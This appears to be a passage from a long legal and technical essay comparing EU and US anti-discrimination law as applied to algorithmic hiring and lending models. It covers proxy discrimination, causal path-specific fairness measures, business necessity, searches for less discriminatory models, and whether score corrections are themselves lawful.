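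The Court of Justice has not adopted the UK formula. *WABE* (2021) concerned employers' rules on religious, political and philosophical signs. A ban on all visible signs was not direct discrimination, because anyone can have a religion or belief. A ban limited to large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require their members to wear a head covering. But someone wearing a large political badge would also break this second rule, so the people it disadvantages do not all share a religion.

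Weerts and colleagues suggest that these cases all involve a deterministic link to the protected attribute. The pregnant woman would not be pregnant, and the Muslim woman would not wear a headscarf, but for the protected attribute. A merely statistical link would lead to indirect discrimination. They acknowledge that no court has stated this rule, but it explains most of the results, and asking whether a link is deterministic is more useful to auditors than asking whether a correlation is high.

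Training material from ERA, the Academy of European Law, summarises *Jyske Finans* (2017), in which a Danish lender asked customers born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association for extra proof of identity. The Court of Justice found no direct discrimination. Ethnic origin depends on several factors, and a country can contain more than one ethnic group, so birthplace alone did not establish a link to ethnic origin.

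*CHEZ* (2015), also known as *Nikolova*, fits the deterministic account less well. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters about six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district and at a normal height elsewhere. The claimant, who ran a shop in the district, was not Roma, so the district did not correspond exactly to Roma ethnicity. The Court of Justice still held that the practice could be direct discrimination if the company had chosen the district because of its Roma residents. According to ERA, the company could rebut a presumption of discrimination only by showing that the practice was not in any way based on who lived there.

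The facts of *CHEZ* resemble redlining, and the case shows that an auditor cannot rule out direct discrimination just because a proxy correlates imperfectly with a protected attribute. The region penalty is not inextricably linked to group membership, but it would still be direct discrimination if the employer had adopted it because many members of group 1 live in the region.

### The Danish housing judgment

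The Court of Justice returned to the question in its judgment of 18 December 2025 in case C-417/23, about a Danish housing law that works much like a simple algorithm. The law classifies a public-housing area as vulnerable if it meets two of four criteria concerning unemployment, education, crime and income. If "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have also made up more than half the residents for five years, the area becomes a "transformation area". Landlords in transformation areas, but not in other vulnerable areas, must plan to reduce the share of public family housing, and may have to sell or demolish homes and end leases.

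Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen argued that this was ethnic discrimination, and a Danish court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. The Court's Grand Chamber, which is reserved for important cases, made several rulings, summarised in the press release *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025). Neither nationality nor country of birth is enough on its own to establish ethnic origin. A criterion that covers many ethnic origins can still be inseparably linked to ethnic origin, and documents from the drafting of the law may help to show this. An increased risk of losing a home can count as less favourable treatment.

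The Court of Justice left the national court to decide whether Denmark had discriminated. That court had to determine whether the criterion was actually based on the ethnic origin of most residents, and whether they were treated less favourably as a result. If not, it would have to consider indirect discrimination, including whether the law was a proportionate way to promote integration. Greco explains in *Access to Public Housing in Denmark Before the CJEU* that a presumption of direct discrimination would shift the burden of proof to the ministry, which would have to show that the law rested only on objective factors unrelated to the residents' ethnic origin.

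The law clearly meets Weerts and colleagues' test for proxy use. If two areas have the same unemployment, crime, education and income, but one has a non-Western population of 45 per cent and the other 55 per cent, only the second can become a transformation area. The dispute is about what "non-Western" stands for. A more precise estimate of the criterion's effect would not resolve that dispute, because the law itself specifies the effect.

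Many commentators thought the answer was clear. De Vries and Ganty wrote in *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) that the guidance left the national court very little room to find no direct discrimination. Ganty went further in *Racialized, but Equal?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) and argued that the Court of Justice had in effect already found direct discrimination.

The Danish Supreme Court disagreed on 23 November 2026. It was ruling on seven other cases, which it had put on hold in 2022 to await the EU judgment, according to Østre Landsret (2023), the Danish court that referred C-417/23. The cases came from Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør, where a housing association had ended 91 leases to keep the area from being classified as a "hard ghetto", the earlier name for a transformation area. The Jerusalem Post's *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard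 line stance on immigration* reports that the Supreme Court held that the "non-Western" criterion was neutral and did not measure ethnic origin. The court said there would have been no direct discrimination even if the association had aimed to reduce the non-Western share to 50 per cent. Jyllands-Posten's *Højesteret* (2026) adds that the judges found nothing in the case to establish indirect discrimination. The court's own notice, Højesteret's *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026), states both conclusions.

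The tenants' lawyer, Eddie Khawaja, objected that the judges had focused on the wording of the law rather than how it worked in practice. The objection has some force, since the Court of Justice had told national courts to look at context and had said that a mixed group could still be defined by ethnic origin. But the Court had also left the final assessment to the national courts, so Ganty's reading went too far. An auditor in another member state should start from the EU judgment, which binds national courts facing a similar issue. The Danish ruling shows that two courts can agree on how a rule works and still classify its main input differently.

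Under the EU judgment, one factor is not enough to establish direct ethnic discrimination. A fraud-detection model that uses only nationality would therefore probably escape such a finding, while one that also uses the birthplace of a person's parents might not. De Vries and Ganty call the single-factor rule a significant loophole, because a surname or nationality can be enough to mark someone as an outsider. An auditor should test such inputs both separately and together, and should not clear a model based on a finding about nationality alone.

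### The same graph in two legal systems

Suppose the warehouse company's model deducts 5 points from applicants who attended a women's college, because past employees from such colleges tended to leave within a year. The model has no field for sex, and nobody at the company has noticed the deduction. The graph is simple:

sex → women's college → score

The path from sex to the score passes through a mediator, so under Plečko and Bareinboim's translation it would count as indirect and fall under disparate impact. That is probably correct in the United States, where a rejected applicant would struggle to prove intent and the company could plead business necessity.

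In the EU the same deduction would probably be direct discrimination. Only women lose the points, and the applicant would not have attended the college but for her sex. If the deduction had a significant influence on her rejection, the company could not use the general defence of objective justification, even if the model's prediction was accurate. The causal graph and the size of the effect are the same under US and EU law, but only US law gives the company a defence based on the needs of the business.

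A very close proxy can still matter in US law as evidence of intent. In *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), the Supreme Court said that "a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews". If someone irrationally targets an activity practised almost exclusively by one group, a court can readily presume an intent to disfavour that group. The inference is weaker if a model produced the deduction and no employee knew about it, at least until an audit reveals it.

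An EU auditor can correct the causal classification by treating an inextricably linked input as part of the protected attribute. Sex and attendance at a women's college would then form one variable with a direct arrow to the score, and a flip test would have to change both together. The auditor has to decide which inputs to combine before running the test, and the case law is a better guide to that decision than the data.

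### A cap on proxy power

US law has no equivalent of the inextricable link and no clear limit on how closely a neutral input may track a protected attribute. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes to set a limit by measuring a system's total proxy power, meaning how strongly its inputs together stand in for protected attributes. Under this proposal, the law would prefer the system with less proxy power when two are equally accurate. If reducing proxy power would make a system slightly less accurate, courts and lawmakers could set a cap and develop it as they learned more about particular inputs. Claimants with access to data for testing would have to find the better system.

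Fagan illustrates the idea with a bank that may not refuse loans because of marital status. Its model predicts default from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint bank accounts they have. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both inputs lose all predictive power, which shows that they had worked only as proxies for divorce. If the bank could predict default equally well with an input unrelated to marital status, such as military service, it should use that instead.

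In Fagan's example, the two inputs already explain all the variation in default, and so does marital status. A regression cannot separate the effects of variables that carry identical information, so the weights on the two inputs need not fall to zero. The method works when a proxy is imperfect, as in the hiring example, where adding group membership reduces the penalty for region from 11.8 points to 10.

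Fagan's comparison of equally accurate systems fits existing US law well. A Title VII claimant can propose a less discriminatory alternative, and an equally accurate model with weaker proxies is a natural candidate. The claimant would still have to show that the model narrows the gap between the groups, because replacing one input with another can reduce proxy power without changing who gets the job, for instance if the original input had little effect near the cut-off. The comparison is less certain to help borrowers, given the dispute over disparate impact in credit.

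The requirement of equal accuracy is a problem when the training data contain past discrimination. In the hiring example, the retrained model predicts the employer's old decisions better with a region penalty of 11.8 points than with one of 10, because the old decisions included a deduction for group 1. Removing the proxy therefore reduces measured accuracy, so Fagan's rule for equally accurate systems would not require the employer to remove it. An auditor should measure accuracy against something the employer legitimately wants, such as job performance, before accepting that a proxy is useful.

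A model could also stay below almost any cap on overall proxy power and still discriminate directly under EU law. If only one applicant in 200 attended a women's college, a deduction for attending one would add very little to the total, but this discrimination would affect every applicant the model rejected because of the deduction. Conversely, an input that closely tracks a protected attribute may be lawful under Title VII because the job requires it. A cap could help a regulator choose which systems to examine first, but whether a system met the cap would not determine whether it was lawful.

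## Business necessity and allowed paths

An input that tracks a protected attribute may still be lawful if the employer needs it. A causal analysis usually represents this defence by labelling a path as allowed, such as the path through the skills test, which carries 6 of the 18 points in the hiring example.

### Resolving and allowed variables

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) calls a variable resolving if the protected attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If the skills test is resolving, two such paths remain in the hiring example, the direct one and the one through career gaps. No path of arrows leads from group membership to region, so this criterion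 does not cover region.

Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptical view, because every path is suspect until someone justifies it. They also proved that no test based on observed data alone can generally detect unresolved discrimination, even if the analyst knows which variables are resolving. This is because two causal graphs can produce identical data, and the same decision may show unresolved discrimination in only one of them.

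Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, describe how a regulator might account for business necessity when testing a bank's lending software. The bank discloses the software's inputs and lets the regulator run it. If the bank wants certain inputs, such as salary, treated as allowed variables, it has to provide evidence of business necessity, for example data showing that without salary its decisions would be so poor that it would stop lending. The software is fair if changing the protected attributes while holding the allowed variables fixed never changes an applicant's result. This criterion has to hold for every applicant, whereas most causal criteria compare probabilities.

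The regulator decides which variables to allow, and Chockler and Halpern expect some of these decisions to be hard. In one example, a state government prefers to hire budget analysts from prestigious universities because such recruits have done best in the past. The preference disadvantages African American applicants, so the government would need a strong business case for using university rank.

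### Matching the real outcome

Labelling a variable as resolving or allowed does not limit the size of the effect that passes through it. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* adds a limit. The analyst first decides which paths belong to a business necessity set. Along a path outside the set, the protected attribute must have no effect on the prediction. Along a path inside the set, the following must hold:

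effect on the prediction = effect on the real outcome

If differences in test results account for 4 points of a gap in actual job performance, the path through the test should account for 4 points of the gap in predicted performance.

In the COMPAS data, race had an effect of 5.1 percentage points on actual reoffending through criminal record and charge, with a margin of error of 1.2 points, and an effect of 7.7 points on the prediction through the same path. Under this condition, even a court that allowed the path could object to the extra 2.6 or 2.7 points, if the difference is statistically reliable. The association through age and sex was 3.2 points for actual reoffending and 3.8 for the prediction, which is close enough to meet the condition.

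If a court allows no causal paths as business necessity (an empty necessity set), the fairness requirement moves towards equal selection rates. If it allows every path, the requirement moves towards predictive parity, which means that among people with the same score, the outcome is equally common in both groups. A model that has learned the true probabilities in its data satisfies predictive parity, so the more paths a court allows, the closer the employer comes to having to show only that its model fits its data.

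### Weak and strong necessity

A model can satisfy this condition and still widen the gap when a cut-off turns scores into decisions. *Mind the Gap* gives an extreme example in which recruiters hired 49 per cent of women and 51 per cent of men. A model whose only input is the applicant's sex gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company sets the cut-off at 0.5, it hires every man and no women, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

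The paper therefore defines two versions of business necessity for an allowed path:

- Under weak necessity, the effect on the score must equal the effect on the real outcome, and the cut-off may not change that effect.
- Under strong necessity, the effect on the score must again equal the effect on the real outcome, but the cut-off may change it by any amount.

Suppose that 70 per cent of male applicants and 50 per cent of female applicants have a doctorate. Recruiters used to hire 60 per cent of applicants with a doctorate and 10 per cent of those without one, whatever their sex, so they hired 45 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women. Software that selects applicants whose predicted chance of being hired is above 50 per cent would hire everyone with a doctorate and nobody else, which would double the gap from 10 points to 20. Strong necessity permits the whole of this gap, while weak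 necessity permits only the original 10 points.

US law is closer to weak necessity, because a claimant can challenge a cut-off even when the job clearly requires the underlying ability. But weak necessity doesn't allow the cut-off to add any disparity, and an employer with a limited number of jobs has to draw a line somewhere. A lottery weighted by the scores would satisfy weak necessity, but it would turn away some of the strongest candidates.

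### The accuracy lost by closing a path

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure what an organisation gives up when it closes a path, meaning that it forces the effect along that path to zero:

path-specific excess loss = prediction error with the path closed − prediction error with the path open

Each error is that of the most accurate model that meets the constraints. The loss from removing one effect can depend on which others the designer has already removed. Direct, indirect and spurious effects can be removed in six orders, so Plečko and Bareinboim average the loss over all six.

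In one experiment, researchers trained neural networks on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending within two years. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffended above one who did not. Closing the indirect path, through criminal record and charge, reduced accuracy by about 12 per cent and the gap between racial groups by 5 points. Closing the spurious path, through age and sex, reduced accuracy by about 6 per cent and the gap by 3 points. Closing the direct path barely reduced accuracy. Closing the spurious path therefore reduced the gap more per unit of accuracy lost than closing the indirect path did.

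In a second experiment, on credit-card defaults, closing the indirect path from sex reduced accuracy by about 5 per cent and narrowed the gap by 1.5 points. The bank in this scenario keeps the path open because the mediators reflect customers' spending behaviour.

A large loss of utility from removing an input may help an employer argue that it needs the input. A Title VII plaintiff has to show that a less discriminatory practice would achieve the same utility. Plečko and Bareinboim misstate this burden when they write that the plaintiff must show that no such practice exists.

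### The legal tests

The US business necessity defence comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had confined Black employees in North Carolina to its lowest-paid department. When Title VII took effect in 1965, the company dropped that policy but required new applicants for its other departments to have a high-school diploma and pass two general aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had completed high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. White employees hired before the requirements continued to do their jobs well without meeting them. The Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful because the company had not shown that they related to job performance.

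In 1989 the Supreme Court weakened the employer's burden. Congress restored it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, but did not define "job related" or "business necessity". In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court read these terms strictly. Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. Almost 60 per cent of men passed, compared with about 12 per cent of women. The court held that the cut-off had to measure the minimum ability needed to do the job successfully, so it was not enough that faster runners might make better officers. The authority later met this standard with further evidence and kept the test.

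The EU test comes from *Bilka* (1986). A German department store excluded part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme unless they had worked full-time for many years. The store said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers avoided late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court of Justice held that the exclusion had to serve a real business need and be appropriate and necessary for meeting it. The directives later adopted a similar test.

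In *CHEZ*, the case about electricity meters in a Roma district, the Court of Justice added a balancing step. Even if no other measure would be equally effective, the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. Title VII has no separate step like this. Path-specific excess loss may therefore be more useful in the EU, where a court could weigh the accuracy an employer would lose against the disadvantage an input causes.

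EU law also has something close to an allowed variable. In *Cadman* (2006), the Court of Justice held that employers can normally use length of service to set pay without justifying it for each job, because experience generally improves performance. A worker can still require a specific justification by presenting evidence that raises serious doubts about whether this is true of their job. Similarly, Chockler and Halpern's regulator can respond to a complaint by testing what happens when a variable is no longer allowed.

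### Practices and variables

Both legal systems assess how an employer uses an input, whereas an allowed variable remains allowed regardless of its use. Suppose the employer in the hiring example doubles the credit for passing the skills test from 30 points to 60. The test's contribution to the gap rises from 6 points to 12, and the whole gap rises from 18 to 24. The amount of unresolved discrimination doesn't change, because the causal graph and the list of resolving variables stay the same. A court would ask whether the job justifies the new weight. The requirement to match the real outcome could reveal the problem, but only if the employer has a sound measure of that outcome.

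Chockler and Halpern show how a bank could use an allowed variable to discriminate by sex. The bank persuades a regulator to let it use salary as an input and convert salaries into a single currency. During the conversion, it changes the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women. A salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321, and the software can then base its decisions on sex alone. To prevent this, the regulator has to check how the bank computes each input.

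Allowing a variable can also make a harmless system appear unfair. Chockler and Halpern imagine software that approves a loan if the applicant either has a high salary or is not impulsive. In their model, every man has a high salary and is impulsive, while every woman has a low salary and is not impulsive. Everyone therefore gets a loan. If salary is an allowed variable, the regulator tests the software by keeping a woman's salary low and changing her sex. The software would refuse the resulting impulsive man with a low salary, so it fails the test. A court would find no disadvantage, because the bank has refused nobody.

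### Department choice at Berkeley

The best-known argument over an allowed path concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell published the figures in *Science* in 1975. The university admitted about 44 per cent of its 8,442 male applicants and 35 per cent of its 4,321 female applicants. (The 14-point gap often used in examples comes from the six largest departments.)

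When Bickel and his co-authors compared men and women within departments, the disadvantage to women disappeared. Of the 85 departments they could test, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six admitted significantly fewer men. Overall, the comparison slightly favoured women. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants.

Kilbertus and colleagues use this case to introduce resolving variables and treat department choice as one. With that label, no overall discrimination against women remains. If the label were removed, the effect through department choice would count as discrimination, even though the arrows in the causal graph and the data would be the same.

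Whether to allow the path through choice of department depends on what a university owes its applicants. One view is that the path should be allowed because an admissions committee can judge only the people who apply to its department. But Bickel and his co-authors thought that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Someone who believes that a university should not pass on this earlier disadvantage could accept every figure in the study and still reject the path. More data on why women chose certain departments would be relevant to this judgement but would not settle it.

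The graph may also omit the practice that a court would examine. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a university with two departments, each of which admits men and women at the same rate:

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Places | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 800 | 200 | 600 | 60% |
| Humanities | 200 | 800 | 200 | 20% |

The university admits 52 per cent of the men and 28 per cent of the women. If it gave each department 400 places, it would admit 40 per cent of both. Compared with an equal split, the allocation of places therefore produces the whole 24-point gap. Because the allocation is the same for every applicant, an analyst would not normally draw it as a variable in a causal graph, and so would never have to decide whether to allow it. The university might be able to justify the allocation, for instance by the demand for engineers, but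 it would have to give that reason.

### Biased measures of performance

The requirement to match the real outcome is useful only if the analyst chooses a suitable outcome. In the hiring example in *Mind the Gap*, the "real outcome" is whether human recruiters hired the applicant. Suppose the employer with the 18-point gap trains a model on its past decisions, and the model exactly reproduces the 3-point effect through career gaps. If career gaps are in the business necessity set, the model passes. But if people with career gaps do the job equally well, the penalty is not job related and the employer's defence fails.

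Using supervisors' ratings instead of past hiring decisions may not solve the problem. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill tried to validate its employment tests by asking supervisors to pick the better employee from each of many pairs. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had applied. The Court of Justice went further in *Danfoss* (1989), which concerned pay supplements that could reward quality of work. It held that if the quality criterion systematically disadvantaged women, the employer must have misapplied it, because women's work is not generally of lower quality.

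A biased rating also distorts path-specific excess loss. If supervisors underrate people with career gaps, a model that ignores career gaps will predict the ratings less accurately. This drop in accuracy is counted as a loss to the employer, although the model may be no worse at identifying good workers. An auditor should therefore ask who produced the outcome data and look for a more objective measure, such as the number of errors in completed orders.

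### A less discriminatory test

Even a valid test may produce a larger gap than the employer needs to accept. In the hiring example, 70 per cent of group 0 and 50 per cent of group 1 pass the skills test. Suppose another test predicts job performance equally well, costs the same, and has pass rates of 65 and 55 per cent. If the employer gives the same 30 points for passing, the path through the test shrinks:

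present test: 30 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 6 points

alternative test: 30 × (0.65 − 0.55) = 3 points

The overall gap falls from 18 points to 15, and the employer still selects 38 per cent of all applicants. Half of the effect along the "allowed" path was therefore unnecessary. If the employer refused to switch to the alternative, it could lose under either US or EU law.

Neither the allowed label nor path-specific excess loss would reveal the problem. Excess loss compares a model that uses the path with one that closes it, and closing the path would lose the information that either test provides. A legal comparison has to include other practices that use the path differently.

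### Searching for less discriminatory models

Models can differ in the same way as tests. If a developer repeats a training procedure with a different random sample of the data, the new model may be equally accurate but select different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. A developer can train many models and choose one with a smaller gap.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method for searching among linear models for one with a smaller gap between groups. They represented business necessity as limits on two kinds of error, such as refusing people who would have repaid and approving people who would not, and used an optimisation program to search within those limits. On consumer finance data, they found that models could produce unnecessary disparities.

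Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, searched by retraining models on the Adult census data and on a German credit dataset. For each method, they generated 10,000 models. They then repeatedly drew up to 100 of them, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records and tested it on another. Utility in their results is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate. The changes on the Adult data are relative to the average model in the search:

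| Model | What varied | Change in gap | Change in utility | Chosen model had the smallest gap on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | Not significant | 73% |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |

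The random forests improved on both measures, although their gaps shrank by only about a point. On the much smaller German dataset, where the initial gap was small, no method reduced it significantly. Plečko and Bareinboim found that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict, but they removed whole causal effects. Laufer and colleagues looked for smaller gains among similar models, and the law can require an employer to make such gains even when it allows the employer to keep the causal path.

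With random forests, the search usually passed over a model that later turned out to have a smaller gap (last column of the table). Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against penalising a company merely because it considered and rejected such a model.

They also proved several limits, including one on how accurate a model can be before a rule with no gap must perform worse. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants in each of two groups, and 300 in the first group and 200 in the second would repay. A perfect model approves only those people, which leaves a gap of 20 points. If the lender instead refused 100 of the creditworthy applicants in the first group, the gap would disappear and the lender would still be right about 90 per cent of applicants. So if false approvals and false refusals count equally, a rule with no gap can match any model that is right at most 90 per cent of the time. This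 undermines a general claim that equal performance with a smaller gap is mathematically impossible, but it does not show that a lender could build such a rule, because the rule relies on knowing who will repay.

Determining whether a less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But when the company knows the full distribution of its applicants, an efficient algorithm can come as close as desired to the smallest possible gap. The company could not use the difficulty of the search as a defence if a claimant found a much better model.

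Laufer and colleagues also warn against judging a claimant's alternative only by its results on existing data. A claimant could write a rule that approves exactly the right people in the company's development data and everyone in its later data. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the first dataset and have no gap on the second, but it would be useless for new applicants. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller gap.

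*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a company stop searching for a less discriminatory model when the expected benefit of training one more no longer exceeds the cost. If training a model costs $1,000 and the company values a one-point reduction in the gap between groups at $100,000, it can stop once the expected reduction is below 0.01 points. The paper's algorithm calculates an upper limit on the expected reduction that holds with high probability. On credit and housing data, the gains fell to hundredths of a percentage point per new model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. Because the company chooses the value it places on a smaller gap, a court would have to check that it had not chosen a low figure to end the search early.

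US law does not specify exactly how much accuracy or money a company must give up to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Hays and colleagues note that the federal housing department stated in 2020 that an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it stated that some additional cost would not rule an alternative out. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes several thresholds that lenders use. Some lenders consider models whose performance is within one or two percentage points of the original, while others accept any model that outperforms their previous system. The same alternative can therefore meet one threshold and fail another.

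*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should have to make a reasonable search themselves. On this view, a system is hardly "necessary" if reasonable effort would uncover an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. The argument is practical, because the company has the data and trains the models. But Title VII expressly requires the claimant to demonstrate an alternative, so a court would have to base the duty on the employer's burden of proving necessity. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, found that lenders already have a minimum set of anti-discrimination practices that is largely absent in other fields.

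A search can also cover more than one type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) compares different types on mortgage data. Even this wider search would not have found the alternative skills test in the hiring example, because the employer had never given it to applicants. The employer would have to collect new data to find it.

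## Whether a corrected model is itself lawful

An employer that finds an unjustified gap in its scoring model may have to change the model, but some changes are themselves discrimination. The employer in the hiring example could cut its 18-point gap to 14 points by no longer penalising applicants who live in the region, or by keeping the penalty and adding 4 points to the chance of every applicant in group 1.

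| Formula | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present formula | 47% | 29% | 18 points | |
| No region penalty | 49% | 35% | 14 points | Everyone in the region, by 10 points |
| 4 points added for group 1 | 47% | 33% | 14 points | Everyone in group 1, by 4 points |

Removing the penalty for living in the region applies the same rule to everyone, including the fifth of group 0 who live there. The added points go only to group 1, including members who live elsewhere and never lost points for their address.

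The present formula also deducts 5 points from everyone in group 1, so adding 4 points would only reduce an existing disadvantage to 1 point. But the employer should remove the whole deduction anyway, because it treats group 1 worse. Removing it brings the gap to 13 points, and either change would then bring it to 9. Once the deduction is gone, adding 4 points is a preference for group 1.

### Methods of correction

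Setting the weight on an input to zero closes every path through that input. The developer needs to know applicants' groups to measure the effect on the gap, but the model doesn't use that information. If the developer then retrains the model, some of the lost weight may shift to other inputs, so the developer needs to measure the gap again.

Nabi and Shpitser instead limit the unfair path-specific effect during training. They argue that correcting the training data would not be enough, because new applicants still come from the unequal world that produced the original data. Their system still uses each new applicant's group as an input when scoring them.

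*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) derives formulas for the most accurate prediction with no unfair effect. The formulas adjust the unconstrained prediction according to the size of the unfair effect and how strongly each prediction contributes to it. The protected attribute is again an input. Corrections that minimise error can lower scores as well as raise them. To close a 4-point gap between two equally large groups with the least squared error, a developer would add 2 points to everyone in the lower-scoring group and subtract 2 from everyone in the other.

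Chiappa and Gillam replace an applicant's mediator values with those the applicant would have had in the other group. Under the equations used earlier, a member of group 1 who has a career gap would have had a 40 per cent chance of having one in group 0. The corrected model therefore deducts an average of 4 points from these applicants instead of 10, but it still deducts 10 from a member of group 0 with the same career gap. Half of group 1 has a career gap, so the group gains 3 points on average, which equals the path-specific effect.

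Other methods use the protected attribute in training but not as an input to the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley tested one on 2,000 simulated job applicants in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017). Past hiring had depended only on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair. When the method adjusted the model towards equal hiring rates, long hair began to raise an applicant's score. The model rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary model would have hired, and it hired some long-haired men. Lipton and colleagues also proved that separate cut-offs for each group are the most accurate way to reach a given gap in hiring rates. If the other inputs fully reveal the attribute, a model without it as an input can reproduce those cut-offs exactly.

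Equalising selection rates does not correct the individual paths. Plečko and Bareinboim proved that training a model to have no total disparity is almost never enough to keep the causal effects small. If the employer added 18 points for everyone in group 1, the selection rates would be equal. The formula would then favour group 1 directly by 13 points, which would offset the group's disadvantages from the skills test, career gaps and region.

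| Method | Attribute used in training | Attribute used at decision time | Score changes because of the person's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping an input | No, only to measure the gap | No | No |
| Hiding the attribute after training | Yes | No | Not openly, but possibly through proxies |
| Constraining a path-specific effect | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Replacing mediator values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
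| Adding points or using separate cut-offs | To set the adjustment | Yes | Yes |

### Title VII and adjusted scores

Section 703(l) of Title VII (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*, 1995) forbids employers to adjust applicants' scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

Congress added the ban in 1991 to stop race norming. The US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, had converted scores on its aptitude test into percentiles within each racial group. A Black applicant who beat 60 per cent of Black test takers received the same score as a white applicant who beat 60 per cent of white test takers, even if the white applicant had answered more questions correctly. A National Academies committee had recommended that score adjustments, possibly of this kind,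 continue.

The Portland State University course outline *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* describes the ban as open to interpretation. It suggests that employers may consider group membership if this makes a test more accurate without increasing its adverse impact. The statute contains no such exception, so an employer that relied on one would take a considerable risk.

The 4 added points violate section 703(l) if the model's score counts as an employment-related test. The section does not define that term, and the employer might argue that a score based partly on addresses and career histories is not such a test. Even then, the added points would be unlawful, because group membership would still be a motivating factor in the decision, and rejected members of group 0 could sue under the same standard as anyone else. Replacing mediator values creates the same problem, since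 two applicants with identical records receive different scores.

The Supreme Court has allowed some preferences under Title VII. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a California county promoted a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75, under a plan to bring women into skilled jobs that almost no women held. But the county did not alter either score, and it treated sex as one factor among several.

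The leading case on correcting a disparate impact is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of promotion exams for firefighters because the highest scorers were mostly white and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The U.S. Supreme Court (2009) held that this was disparate treatment. An employer may take such action only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large gap in results was not enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The Court added that this standard is consistent with the ban on adjusting scores.

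Under *Ricci*, the timing of a correction matters. The Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Lipton and colleagues see a parallel with methods that use the protected attribute only in training. An employer that removes the region penalty before its next round of hiring is likewise redesigning a test. If it ranks the applicants and then cancels the ranking because too many members of group 0 came top, it is in much the same position as New Haven.

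### Students for Fair Admissions

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-based university admissions. According to Fagan, it did so because the programmes had no sufficiently measurable objectives, used race negatively, relied on stereotypes and had no end point. A university may still consider how race has affected a particular applicant's life, for example if the applicant showed courage in overcoming discrimination.

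The decision concerned the Constitution and the statute on recipients of federal money, so it does not directly govern private employers under Title VII. Its reasoning still counts against replacing mediator values, because that method attributes part of a group 1 applicant's career gap to group membership without evidence about why that applicant stopped working.

The Court also said that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Fagan takes this to rule out neutral variables that a university chooses to exclude a racial group, while allowing variables that merely correlate with race. A developer who knowingly used hair length to favour women would be vulnerable to a similar argument. Removing the region penalty is safer because the employer is dropping a criterion rather than looking for one that tracks group membership. Title VII also requires employers to abandon criteria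 with an unjustified disparate impact, and they can hardly comply without looking at the impact.

Scholars disagree about whether using race only in training needs special justification. Fagan cites Pauline Kim, who argues that some methods of removing bias are not discrimination and need none, and Jason Bent, who thinks that race-aware methods need the same justification as affirmative action. Kim's position is more convincing when the method corrects an error, for instance by adding examples of a group whose performance the model predicts badly, than when it forces equal selection rates.

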